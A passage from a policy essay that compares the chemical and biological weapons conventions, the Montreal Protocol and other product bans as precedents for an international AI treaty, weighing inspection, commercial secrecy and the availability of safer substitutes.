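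Vaynman and Volpe give a somewhat different account, in which officials persuaded a reluctant industry to accept inspections. They argue that this worked because governments already inspected chemical plants for safety and pollution, and because the technology was old enough to hold few valuable secrets. Their explanation is plausible for the early years and for bulk chemicals, but it fits the 1991 proposal less well and doesn't describe firms like Dixie.

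### The ratification fight

By April 1997, enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect on the 29th, with or without the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association campaigned hard for Senate approval. Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate committee that the industry had annual sales of more than $365 billion and gave it a letter of support from the association's board.

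Smaller companies and firms outside the chemical industry were more hostile, partly because they were unsure what the rules required. Wayne Spears, who manufactured plastic pipe fittings, said that uncertainty about the treaty had put an expansion and a couple of hundred jobs on hold. After Spears had left, Senator Joe Biden replied that the company faced no inspections. It did not face routine inspections, but it could face challenge inspections. Sterling Chemicals executives took both sides. One signed the association's letter, while another sent the committee a letter of the same date calling foreign inspectors in the company's plants "not acceptable."

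The Commerce Department expected the burden to be modest. It estimated that about 2,000 American sites would file declarations, and that more than 90% would need only a three-page form giving their location and approximate output, with no chemical named. About 40 commercial sites a year would receive a routine inspection. The Business and Industrial Council predicted that inspections would cost each company $10,000 to $500,000, and argued that large corporations favored the treaty because they could absorb the expense more easily than their small competitors. Webber pointed out that a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million.

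Companies also had a commercial reason to want the treaty. It required members to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed outside, as governments had already done in ozone policy. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the main penalties, due in May 2000, as automatic. They would have hit American exporters if the United States had not ratified the treaty. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, 53 chief executives warned that "we stand to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales."

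People usually cite a figure of $600 million a year. A Massachusetts senator who supported the treaty used it in the debate of April 23 and attributed it to "many in the industry" without saying how it was calculated, so it is best read as a lobby's rough estimate. Even if accurate, it was only 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports, and the association had supported a ban for almost two decades by then. The trade rules probably made the association's campaign more urgent, but they don't explain why it changed sides.

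The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested a different commercial motive: the association might be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, because the convention encourages trade among members. Webber called similar accusations shameful. A Commerce Department official testified that the United States would keep its own export controls on Iran and Libya even if they joined.

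The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, five days before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Supporters had accepted 28 conditions, including one that requires a search warrant if a company refuses an inspection. Opponents cited business costs as only part of their case. Inhofe spoke mainly about cheating, Russia's record on earlier treaties, and hostile states that would never join. Four former defense secretaries opposed ratification on security grounds.

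### The ban in operation

The convention now has 193 members. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified that eight countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, including more than 70,000 metric tons of the most dangerous category. Fourteen countries had declared 97 weapons factories. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to lawful production.

Industry inspections continue at a steady pace, though most plants are rarely visited. Eighty-three countries declared relevant activities for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). In 2025 inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites in 39 countries: 11 to Schedule 1 facilities, 49 to Schedule 2, 10 to Schedule 3 and 130 to other chemical plants. Most inspections therefore go to the broad group of ordinary factories that the industry had wanted to include. The OPCW plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its head warned in March that rising travel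 costs and poor security could prevent it from completing this year's program.

The record on cheating is worse. Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons that a country declares or that they find themselves. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but its former government concealed much of its program and went on using chemical weapons. Of the 26 problems that inspectors have found in Syria's declarations, 19 remain unresolved. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. The new Syrian authorities told the team that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

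### What carries over to AI

The general purpose criterion would be the easiest part of the Convention to copy. A treaty could, for example, forbid developing or using AI to make biological weapons while still allowing medical research. It would cover AI systems that nobody has invented yet, just as the chemical ban covers new chemicals. Because it would ban only certain uses, it would cost lawful businesses little.

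An AI ban based on purpose would be harder to enforce without the convention's test of types and quantities. Tons of nerve agent are evidence of a weapons program, but the size of an AI model is little evidence of its owner's purpose, because the same model can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory. Such a ban would also cover only intended harm, so developers who lost control of a system they built to write software would not have violated it. Preventing that loss of control would require a ban on certain AI behaviors or a limit on capabilities.

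The schedules are a less promising template for AI. They work because the most dangerous chemicals, which face the strictest rules, have hardly any customers. With general AI models, the skills that help programmers tend to help people who attack computer systems too, so a capability limit would apply the strictest rules to the industry's best products. A list might still work for specialized tools that few businesses need, such as software for designing pathogens. But it would be hard to keep current, because developers can retrain a model within days. Even the schedules, which list chemicals that don't change, took years to include the Novichok agents.

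The industry's history supports a limited form of the economic argument. American chemical companies fought a weak rule while some of them made chemical weapons, then supported a far stronger one once none of them did. Other things had changed too, including public opinion, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If it holds, AI companies should readily accept a ban on self-copying or weapons work, which they don't sell, but resist a limit on general capability, which they do. By the time of the Senate vote, the US government had also stopped making chemical weapons, in 1990, and begun destroying its stockpile, so the convention mostly required other countries to follow. No leading power has made a similar decision about its most capable AI.

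AI also has no close equivalent of a nerve agent stockpile, which inspectors could weigh and watch being destroyed. A trained model is a computer file, and a developer who deletes one copy in front of witnesses may have another elsewhere. Chips and data centers are easier to count, but they are also used for other computing, so destroying them would be more like demolishing the chemical industry than like destroying a weapons stockpile.

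The inspections would also be hard to copy for AI. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialized units, whereas AI is widely integrated into militaries, a problem Vaynman and Volpe warn about. Inspecting companies would be hard too. A frontier developer is more like Dixie than an ethylene producer, because much of its advantage lies in methods that competitors can't buy. Biotechnology companies, which were in a similar position, strongly opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

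## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors to enforce the ban. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Article I forbids biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) describes this wording as broad enough to cover future inventions. Like the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion, it makes legality depend on purpose, so a drug company may grow dangerous bacteria to make a vaccine. No lawful company sold germ weapons, so the prohibition itself cost business almost nothing.

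A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspected state may hold a veto. By 1998 the Council had never ordered an investigation under the convention. This weakness became hard to ignore in the early 1990s. Iraq's germ weapons program caused alarm during the Gulf War, and in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to offensive weapons work at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax had broken out near a secret Soviet facility in 1979.

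According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), a defense of the American position, the United States was still blocking talks on an inspection agreement in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a technical study. The study's experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the convention (Revill, Borrie and Lennane 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). President Bill Clinton's administration also doubted that compliance could be verified, but thought that more openness would deter cheating. In 1994 the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and it began work in Geneva in January 1995.

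### What the draft protocol required

The draft protocol would have required countries to declare each year the sites best suited to weapons work, such as biodefense laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made routine visits to some of these sites and investigated alleged violations at any site, declared or not. Companies could still have sold medicines, but they would have had to complete paperwork, host inspectors and risk revealing confidential information.

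Routine visits divided the Western countries. Most European governments, along with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, wanted inspectors to visit randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations and deter misuse. The United States and Japan objected that random visits would burden companies and expose their secrets, but would miss violations because these were more likely at hidden sites. Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, ten for each of five regional groups. Developing countries wanted visits distributed according to the number of declared sites, which would have sent most inspectors to the West.

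Delegates also disagreed about how to start an investigation of a suspected violation. Some wanted it to go ahead unless the new organization's governing council voted to stop it. Others, worried about harassment and espionage, wanted the council to approve it first. In January 1998 the United States supported prior approval by a simple majority. It rejected random visits and proposed instead voluntary visits and compulsory visits to resolve doubts about a country's declaration. To protect secrets, many delegations wanted to adopt "managed access" from the chemical weapons treaty.

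By the end of the process, the draft contained more than 1,000 passages in brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise version in late March 2001, according to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. The compromise kept the declarations, the investigations and a limited program of "transparency visits" to declared sites.

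### The drug industry's objections

The United States had the world's largest drug industry, worth about $100 billion in 1998, and much of that value lay in research that a visitor might steal. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in a single microorganism that makes human insulin. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a bill in Congress in November 1999 called the drug and biotechnology industries "a national asset" and warned that losing one bacterial strain during an inspection could cost billions.

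The industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), endorsed the convention's goals in 1996 but wanted a much weaker protocol than the Europeans did. It would accept inspections only after an allegation of cheating, and only if three-quarters of the governing council voted for them. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on which information was confidential. PhRMA feared that a false accusation could make a member that produced vaccines look like a weapons producer.

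Tucker partly blames the White House for this resistance. American negotiators had consulted chemical companies from 1978 on, but National Security Council staff largely left drug companies out and did not consult PhRMA on the January 1998 position. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, gives a different explanation, that chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" about their part in chemical warfare and drug companies had no such history.

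Some of the industry's own scientists thought PhRMA was wrong. Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher, describes their views in a debate published by the BioWeapons Prevention Project, *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011). These scientists, who had spent decades in American drug companies, believed that skilled inspectors could tell a lawful plant from a disguised weapons plant without learning trade secrets. Companies already let the Food and Drug Administration arrive unannounced, search the records and stay as long as it liked. The group gave the 2001 draft a "D" because the inspection teams were too small and the site tours too short.

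Companies have less to fear from the Food and Drug Administration than from an international team that might include a rival country's nationals, and the scientists were not speaking for their companies. They proposed testing their views with trial inspections, in a plan that the think tank CSIS published in 2004. Smithson wrote that the US government had not taken up the plan by 2011. Earlier trials had mixed results. VERTIC, a research group on treaty verification, reported in the same BWPP debate that American trials in 1995 and 1996 found the loss of information to be a problem, while British trials found that managed access could offset it.

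### Washington's reasons

The US Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted lighter inspections, while the National Security Council wanted more intrusive ones, so the American delegation in Geneva had no agreed position for the first three years of negotiations. They compromised in January 1998, only when a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections made the lack of a position embarrassing. Even then, the Pentagon still considered the convention unverifiable.

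On July 25, 2001, six months into George W. Bush's presidency, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the chairman's text, even with changes. The Washington Post's *U.S. kills germ warfare pact* (2001) attributed the decision to risks to American commerce and national security. Mahley cited both, but more of his full statement, in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”* (2001), is about the objection that the inspections would not work.

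The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and these kept changing. Countries would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those, mostly in countries that nobody suspected. Mahley said US officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

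Mahley argued that inspections could expose trade secrets, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a product's market and its layout can reveal how the company keeps costs down. A company that covered its equipment to hide such details might look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. Mahley also said that the United States had the most extensive biodefense program of any country in the talks, and therefore the most national security information at risk. Some delegations wanted to dissolve the Australia Group, through which about 30 industrialized countries informally coordinated export controls on dangerous germs and equipment. Mahley called any weakening of such controls "flatly unacceptable."

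### How much trade secrets mattered

If Mahley was right that no inspection could work, the protocol would have failed even if the drug companies had given up all their secrets. Commercial risk could still matter, because Mahley was weighing the protocol's usefulness against its risks, and a government that expects almost no benefit will refuse even a modest commercial risk.

Not everyone agreed that the benefit was so small. Tucker points out that UN inspectors in Iraq had audited records and discovered 17 tons of imported bacterial culture medium that the Iraqis could not account for. But those inspectors had powers that no country would grant voluntarily. Mahley testified at a House hearing two weeks before the rejection, and the State Department published the text as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Another witness, Leonard, argued that completing the imperfect protocol would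 improve American security.

Commercial secrecy is also hard to separate from military secrecy, because the same rules protect both. PhRMA and the Pentagon both opposed random visits, so the outcome doesn't show whose objection counted for more. In 2009 President Barack Obama's administration also refused to revive the talks, arguing that a protocol would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security. VERTIC noted that the administration did not cite the loss of commercial information. Governments don't always state their motives, but the refusal evidently did not depend on the commercial argument.

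Ward thinks the talks would have failed whatever Washington did, because the group needed consensus and some members had incompatible aims. Russia wanted the protocol to define the convention's key terms and to set quantities of germs below which a site would count as innocent. Ward suspects Russia hoped to shield a continuing weapons program. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the campaign against export controls. One bracketed passage in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft would have committed members never to use the convention to restrict peaceful transfers. Developing countries also proposed replacing random inspections with technical help visits when many such visits were requested.

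Ward's prediction is plausible, though nobody can test it. In the days before Mahley spoke, more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments in the talks had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. That didn't guarantee they would agree on final wording, and in May seven countries, including China, Iran and Pakistan, had asked to return to the old bracketed draft. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks as Australian and New Zealand diplomats, write that the American rejection catalyzed the collapse, but that other major powers shared some of Washington's concerns. Most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification."

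Trade secrets therefore look like a contributing cause of the protocol's failure. They gave the United States one more reason to refuse, and they deprived the protocol of the industry support that had helped the chemical treaty through the Senate. Doubts about inspection and worries about biodefense might well have led it to refuse anyway. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) similarly describes several causes: disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls, all harder to resolve because the technology is difficult to inspect.

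The United States had the most commerce to protect, and the size of its industry also gave it almost a veto over the protocol. Some members wanted to approve the protocol without the United States, but Tóth saw no sense in continuing without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group. An inspection system that missed so many of the relevant plants would have been much less useful. The United States and China would have similar leverage over any inspection of AI developers.

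### The convention since 2001

The ban stayed in force after the talks collapsed. According to USINFO (2001), a State Department news service, Mahley told reporters that the 143 members were still bound by it. The Bush administration offered its own proposals for strengthening the convention, but a group of American industry experts warned in the Stimson Center's *Compliance Through Science* that they could lead to weak and fragmented action.

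Members tried again in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) leaves the Ad Hoc Group's mandate unchanged, so governments could in principle resume the old protocol talks.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by announcing that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." This was a change of tone after more than two decades of American resistance to verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant," according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel found experts divided on how useful AI would be, but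 none who thought it could fill the verification gap by itself. Fluegel also suggested that the chance to export American AI might keep the administration interested, in which case commercial interests would for once favor stronger enforcement.

Little came of the proposal in the following months. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the White House published no plan and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva. Instead, officials from four US departments held a lunchtime event there. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the last paragraph of his speech, he turned to verification, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI.

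The working group failed to finish its report that month and scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026. The draft included a new body to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly legally binding ones. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August session the group had five negotiating days left and still disagreed about transfer controls. The next review conference is due in 2027. On December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

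### A ban without enforcement

States outlawed biological weapons despite high commercial stakes, because the ban left every lawful product alone. Those stakes helped to block enforcement, which would have brought foreign inspectors into the plants where companies made those products. With an AI treaty, governments might likewise readily ban self-copying AI but fail to agree on who may examine a developer's models.

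Such a treaty would still have some value. Guterres credits the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. But the Soviet Union belonged to it and ran a massive biological weapons program anyway, so a government that fears a rival's AI would want more than that rival's promise to comply.

AI may be easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because the chips and power that frontier training needs are more visible than the contents of a fermenter, which might hold beer or a biological agent. To protect developers' secrets, Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal whether a developer has complied and as little else as possible, and that let the developer check what the monitors collected. Whether such systems would hold up against a hostile government remains, in Daley's word, "conjecture."

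## The Montreal Protocol and other bans on profitable products

Unlike the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, the Montreal Protocol took lawful products off the market. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators, expanded insulating foam, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. Three years later they agreed to stop making them. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. They do this whatever people use them for, so the protocol limits the chemicals themselves. A limit on AI capabilities would also apply regardless of purpose, which makes the protocol the closest of the older precedents.

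### DuPont's change of position

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable. World output exceeded a million tons a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, and the American company DuPont made nearly a quarter of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988. This market was tiny compared with the whole American chemical industry, but many other businesses depended on CFCs. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories built in 1987 used them.

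The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned most CFC sprays. European governments did not follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, which also left them with idle factories and weak prices. DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when pressure for regulation eased.

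In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's own scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont supported an international limit on emissions and said substitutes could be available in about five years if companies had the necessary incentives. But it still opposed cuts, and when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year later, a company spokeswoman said cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard." DuPont nevertheless supported the protocol, which it preferred to stricter rules in the United States alone.

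On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." The letter appears in *Du Pont: A Case Study in the 3D Corporate Strategy*, which is hostile to the company. Later that month, a scientific panel set up by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Glas, who ran the division that sold them, gave the turn of the century as the target for stopping in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

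DuPont attributed the decision to science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers didn't need to, because they had understood the commercial case since 1986. CFCs earned little, and the substitutes were harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could charge more. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, also pointed out that the patents on CFCs had expired, though DuPont officials denied that this influenced them. DuPont probably made the announcement when it did because of the panel's findings, and it could afford to because it expected a new market.

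Britain resisted for longer. CFC exports earned it foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another large producer. The 50% cut was a compromise between the European Community, which wanted only a freeze, and the United States, which proposed a 95% cut. By 1990 ICI had also seen that it could make money from substitutes, and the Community was pressing for a complete phaseout.

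### What the United States expected to gain

The American government's estimates were unusually favorable to the protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) takes the figures from a book by the economist Scott Barrett, who got them from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1985 dollars, the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the cost would be the same and the benefits would still be $1,373 billion.

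These estimates count deaths as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein notes that the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look desirable. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been 17 times the costs. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and this finding helped settle a dispute within Ronald Reagan's administration between the EPA and skeptical budget officials.

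Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Influential studies found that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than it would gain, and the United States refused to join. On this account, governments weigh an industry's value against the harm they expect at home, an assumption that the economic argument about AI usually leaves unstated. For ozone, officials could multiply a projected number of cancers by a value per life. Experts disagree much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a similar calculation would depend mostly on whose estimate a government accepted.

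### How the protocol works

Industry had time to adapt because the cuts came in stages. The original text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, froze consumption at its 1986 level, then required a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998. It also let members tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of all members' consumption. Such a decision binds even the members that voted against it. The schedule soon became much stricter. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*, richer countries had to end production and consumption of the main CFCs by January 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution, which later decisions transformed. An AI treaty would have an even greater need for a way to tighten its rules, because AI is changing so quickly.

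Exemptions protect users who have no alternative. Members can permit production for uses they agree are essential, and asthma inhalers were the best-known example. According to a UNEP meeting report, the conditions include that users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their need and that existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. The definitions in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also exclude chemicals that factories entirely use up in making other chemicals. Users must justify an exception under the Montreal Protocol, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any purpose it does not forbid. Some exceptions last a long time. In July 2026 members were still discussing the use of halon 1301, a fire-suppressing gas, in civil aircraft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

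Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. The article also provides for bans on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that members never had to impose these restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because the restrictions would also have protected members' own industries from competitors who moved production abroad, a danger DuPont had raised. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted its own trade rules. A similar threat might bring smaller countries into an AI treaty, since few of them make advanced chips, but it would be much less effective against the United States or China.

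Developing countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of the CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to cover the costs through a Multilateral Fund. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, and its budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, according to the fund. The fund has provided $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

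That support may be weakening. Before members met in Kigali in November 2026, experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is little more than half the lower estimate.

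Governments report their own production and trade, so the protocol never needed the factory inspections that drug companies feared. Scientists can check the reports by measuring the gases in the atmosphere, which reveals cheating without exposing trade secrets. The method is imperfect, and gaps between measurements and reported emissions were among the more contentious subjects at the members' 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a think tank that covers environmental talks. Secretly training an AI model would leave no such trace in the atmosphere, though the data center would use a lot of electricity.

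DuPont expected the substitutes for CFCs to cost two to five times as much, while Maxwell and Briscoe give a projection of five to ten times for the two main types. Customers could tolerate the higher price because a refrigerator contains only a little coolant. They worried more about whether they could get the new chemicals in time and whether their existing equipment would still work. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

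The producers gained less than they had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did. Another group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The protocol's members agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs too, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

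The ozone layer is now healing, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The protocol therefore shows that states will sometimes ban a profitable product used in many industries, contrary to the simplest version of the economic argument. But it had advantages that other treaties lacked.

### Mercury, tobacco, asbestos and plastics

Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013. It is named after a Japanese city where a chemical plant poisoned thousands of people by discharging mercury compounds into the sea. Mercury is a minor commodity, but manufacturers used it in batteries, lamps, thermometers and chlorine production. The convention bans new mercury mines and sets end dates for many of these products and processes. In 2025 members agreed to phase out mercury dental fillings by 2034. The convention is much weaker on small-scale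 gold mining, the largest source of mercury pollution, where governments promised only to reduce mercury use and to end it where feasible. More than ten million people work in such mines, and many use mercury because it is a cheap and simple way to extract gold.

Cigarettes are a far bigger business, with sales of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Tobacco kills more than seven million people annually, yet the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention does not ban it. The convention instead commits more than 180 members to measures such as health warnings, smoke-free public places and restrictions on advertising. Tobacco companies lobbied to weaken the text, and members agreed to protect their health policies from the industry's influence. Many governments also profit from smoking through heavy cigarette taxes, and China's government owns the world's largest cigarette maker.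 More than a billion people use tobacco, many of them addicted, so a ban would also have been hard to enforce.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the clearest failure, because the proposed rule was mild and the industry is small. Builders in some countries still use it in cement roofing, although asbestos causes cancer and dozens of countries have banned it. World output is a little over a million tons a year, about half of it from Russia. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of the chemicals on its list to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept them, but it doesn't ban the chemicals. The convention's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile, but members must agree by consensus, and a few countries, led by producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked the listing since 2006, including in 2025.

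Canada's behavior suggests that commercial interests matter here. It helped block the listing while it still mined chrysotile. Its last mines stopped work in 2011, and the next year the government said it would no longer object. American chemical companies had changed their position in a similar way after leaving the weapons business.

The plastics talks had the most commerce at stake. The world produces more than 400 million metric tons of plastic a year, for uses from food packaging to medical equipment. In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty by the end of 2024. About 100 countries wanted it to limit production. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers, for whom plastics are a growing market, wanted it to deal mainly with waste, and the United States also opposed production limits. Petrochemical companies fought a cap on production, while large consumer brands such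 as Unilever and Nestlé asked for common binding rules. The talks missed their deadline and broke down in Geneva in August 2025. Governments kept the process open and chose a new chair in February 2026, but that month Wagner (2026), in *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025 report*, still called the negotiations "stymied."

### What separates success from failure

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain the results. The entries are rough judgments, and five cases are too few to isolate any one cause.

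| Product | Substitutes | Producers | Private gain from joining | Harm visible at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | In development, at higher prices | A few chemical companies | New markets, and continued trade with members | High | Near-total ban |
| Mercury | Good for most products, poor for small gold mines | Many manufacturers and millions of miners | Small | High in some places | Product bans, but a weak rule on gold mining |
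| Tobacco | Few in 2003 | Large companies and state monopolies | Little | High | Regulation without a ban |
| Chrysotile | Good, but mostly from other companies | Mines in a few countries | None for producers | Delayed by decades | No listing |
| Plastics | Good for some uses only | Petrochemical companies and oil states | Little for oil states | Litter obvious, health effects less so | No treaty |

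The availability of substitutes fits the results best. Mercury is the most useful comparison, because in one treaty the same governments banned products that manufacturers could replace and hesitated where miners had no equally cheap method. Chrysotile also has good substitutes, but they didn't help, because the profits go to companies that make other fibers and roofing materials, and a Russian mine cannot switch to making those as easily as DuPont could switch to new coolants. Substitutes do the most to win over an industry when the companies losing the old market can sell the replacements.

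This also explains why concentration among producers can help or hurt efforts to restrict a product. Negotiators needed the cooperation of only a few CFC companies, which had a new product to sell. Chrysotile production is also concentrated, but its producers have nothing to gain from a listing and a strong incentive to persuade their governments to object. The voting rules made this worse, because a few countries can block a decision under the Rotterdam Convention, whereas two-thirds of the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers.

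Visible harm seems to help bring about a ban, but it isn't enough. Smoking kills people in every country, and governments still regulate tobacco rather than ban it. Governments may also need to see harm happen before they agree to this kind of treaty. Scientists had measured the ozone hole before governments agreed to cut CFCs, and Minamata's victims had suffered for decades before the mercury treaty. With AI, it could be too late to act once the harm has happened.

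Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and CFC production was similarly concentrated. Whether those AI companies would behave like DuPont or like the asbestos mines depends largely on whether they have something else to sell.

### Does AI have a substitute?

A substitute for dangerous AI would do the work customers pay for without the capabilities a treaty forbids. The main candidates are narrower systems built for one kind of task and less autonomous systems that advise people and wait for approval before acting.

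There is a good case that these would be enough for much of the economy. A hospital that wants help reading scans does not need a system that can also write software and attack computer networks. A bank can use AI to draft reports while its staff make the decisions. The frontier developers have the engineers, data centers and customers to sell such products, much as DuPont had the laboratories to develop new coolants. The substitutes don't have to be cheap, or even finished, when governments sign a treaty. DuPont had dropped its research because customers wouldn't pay more for a safer chemical, and regulation gave them a reason to. A limit on the most capable general systems might likewise make it profitable to invest in safer designs that now lose out to more powerful models. Developers good at designing them would gain an advantage over rivals, so the industry might split, as it did over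 CFCs.

The case against the comparison is that customers would notice the substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but an AI system that stops for approval does less than one that can work alone for days. If companies buy AI mainly to save labor, autonomy is part of what they pay for, and a worker's time costs far more than a refrigerator's coolant. Economists would have to estimate how much growth the world would lose by keeping AI assistive. A narrow AI system would be an even worse substitute for a company that wants AI to do scientific research in many fields, where the largest gains are predicted.

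It is also harder to tell whether an AI substitute is safe. Chemists knew that a coolant without chlorine would not destroy ozone the way CFCs did. "Narrow" has no precise meaning for AI, and a narrow system can still be dangerous, for instance if it designs pathogens. A less autonomous system may not stay that way, because users can connect it to software that approves its actions automatically. Even HFCs, the chlorine-free substitute for CFCs, created a different problem that took decades to bring under control.

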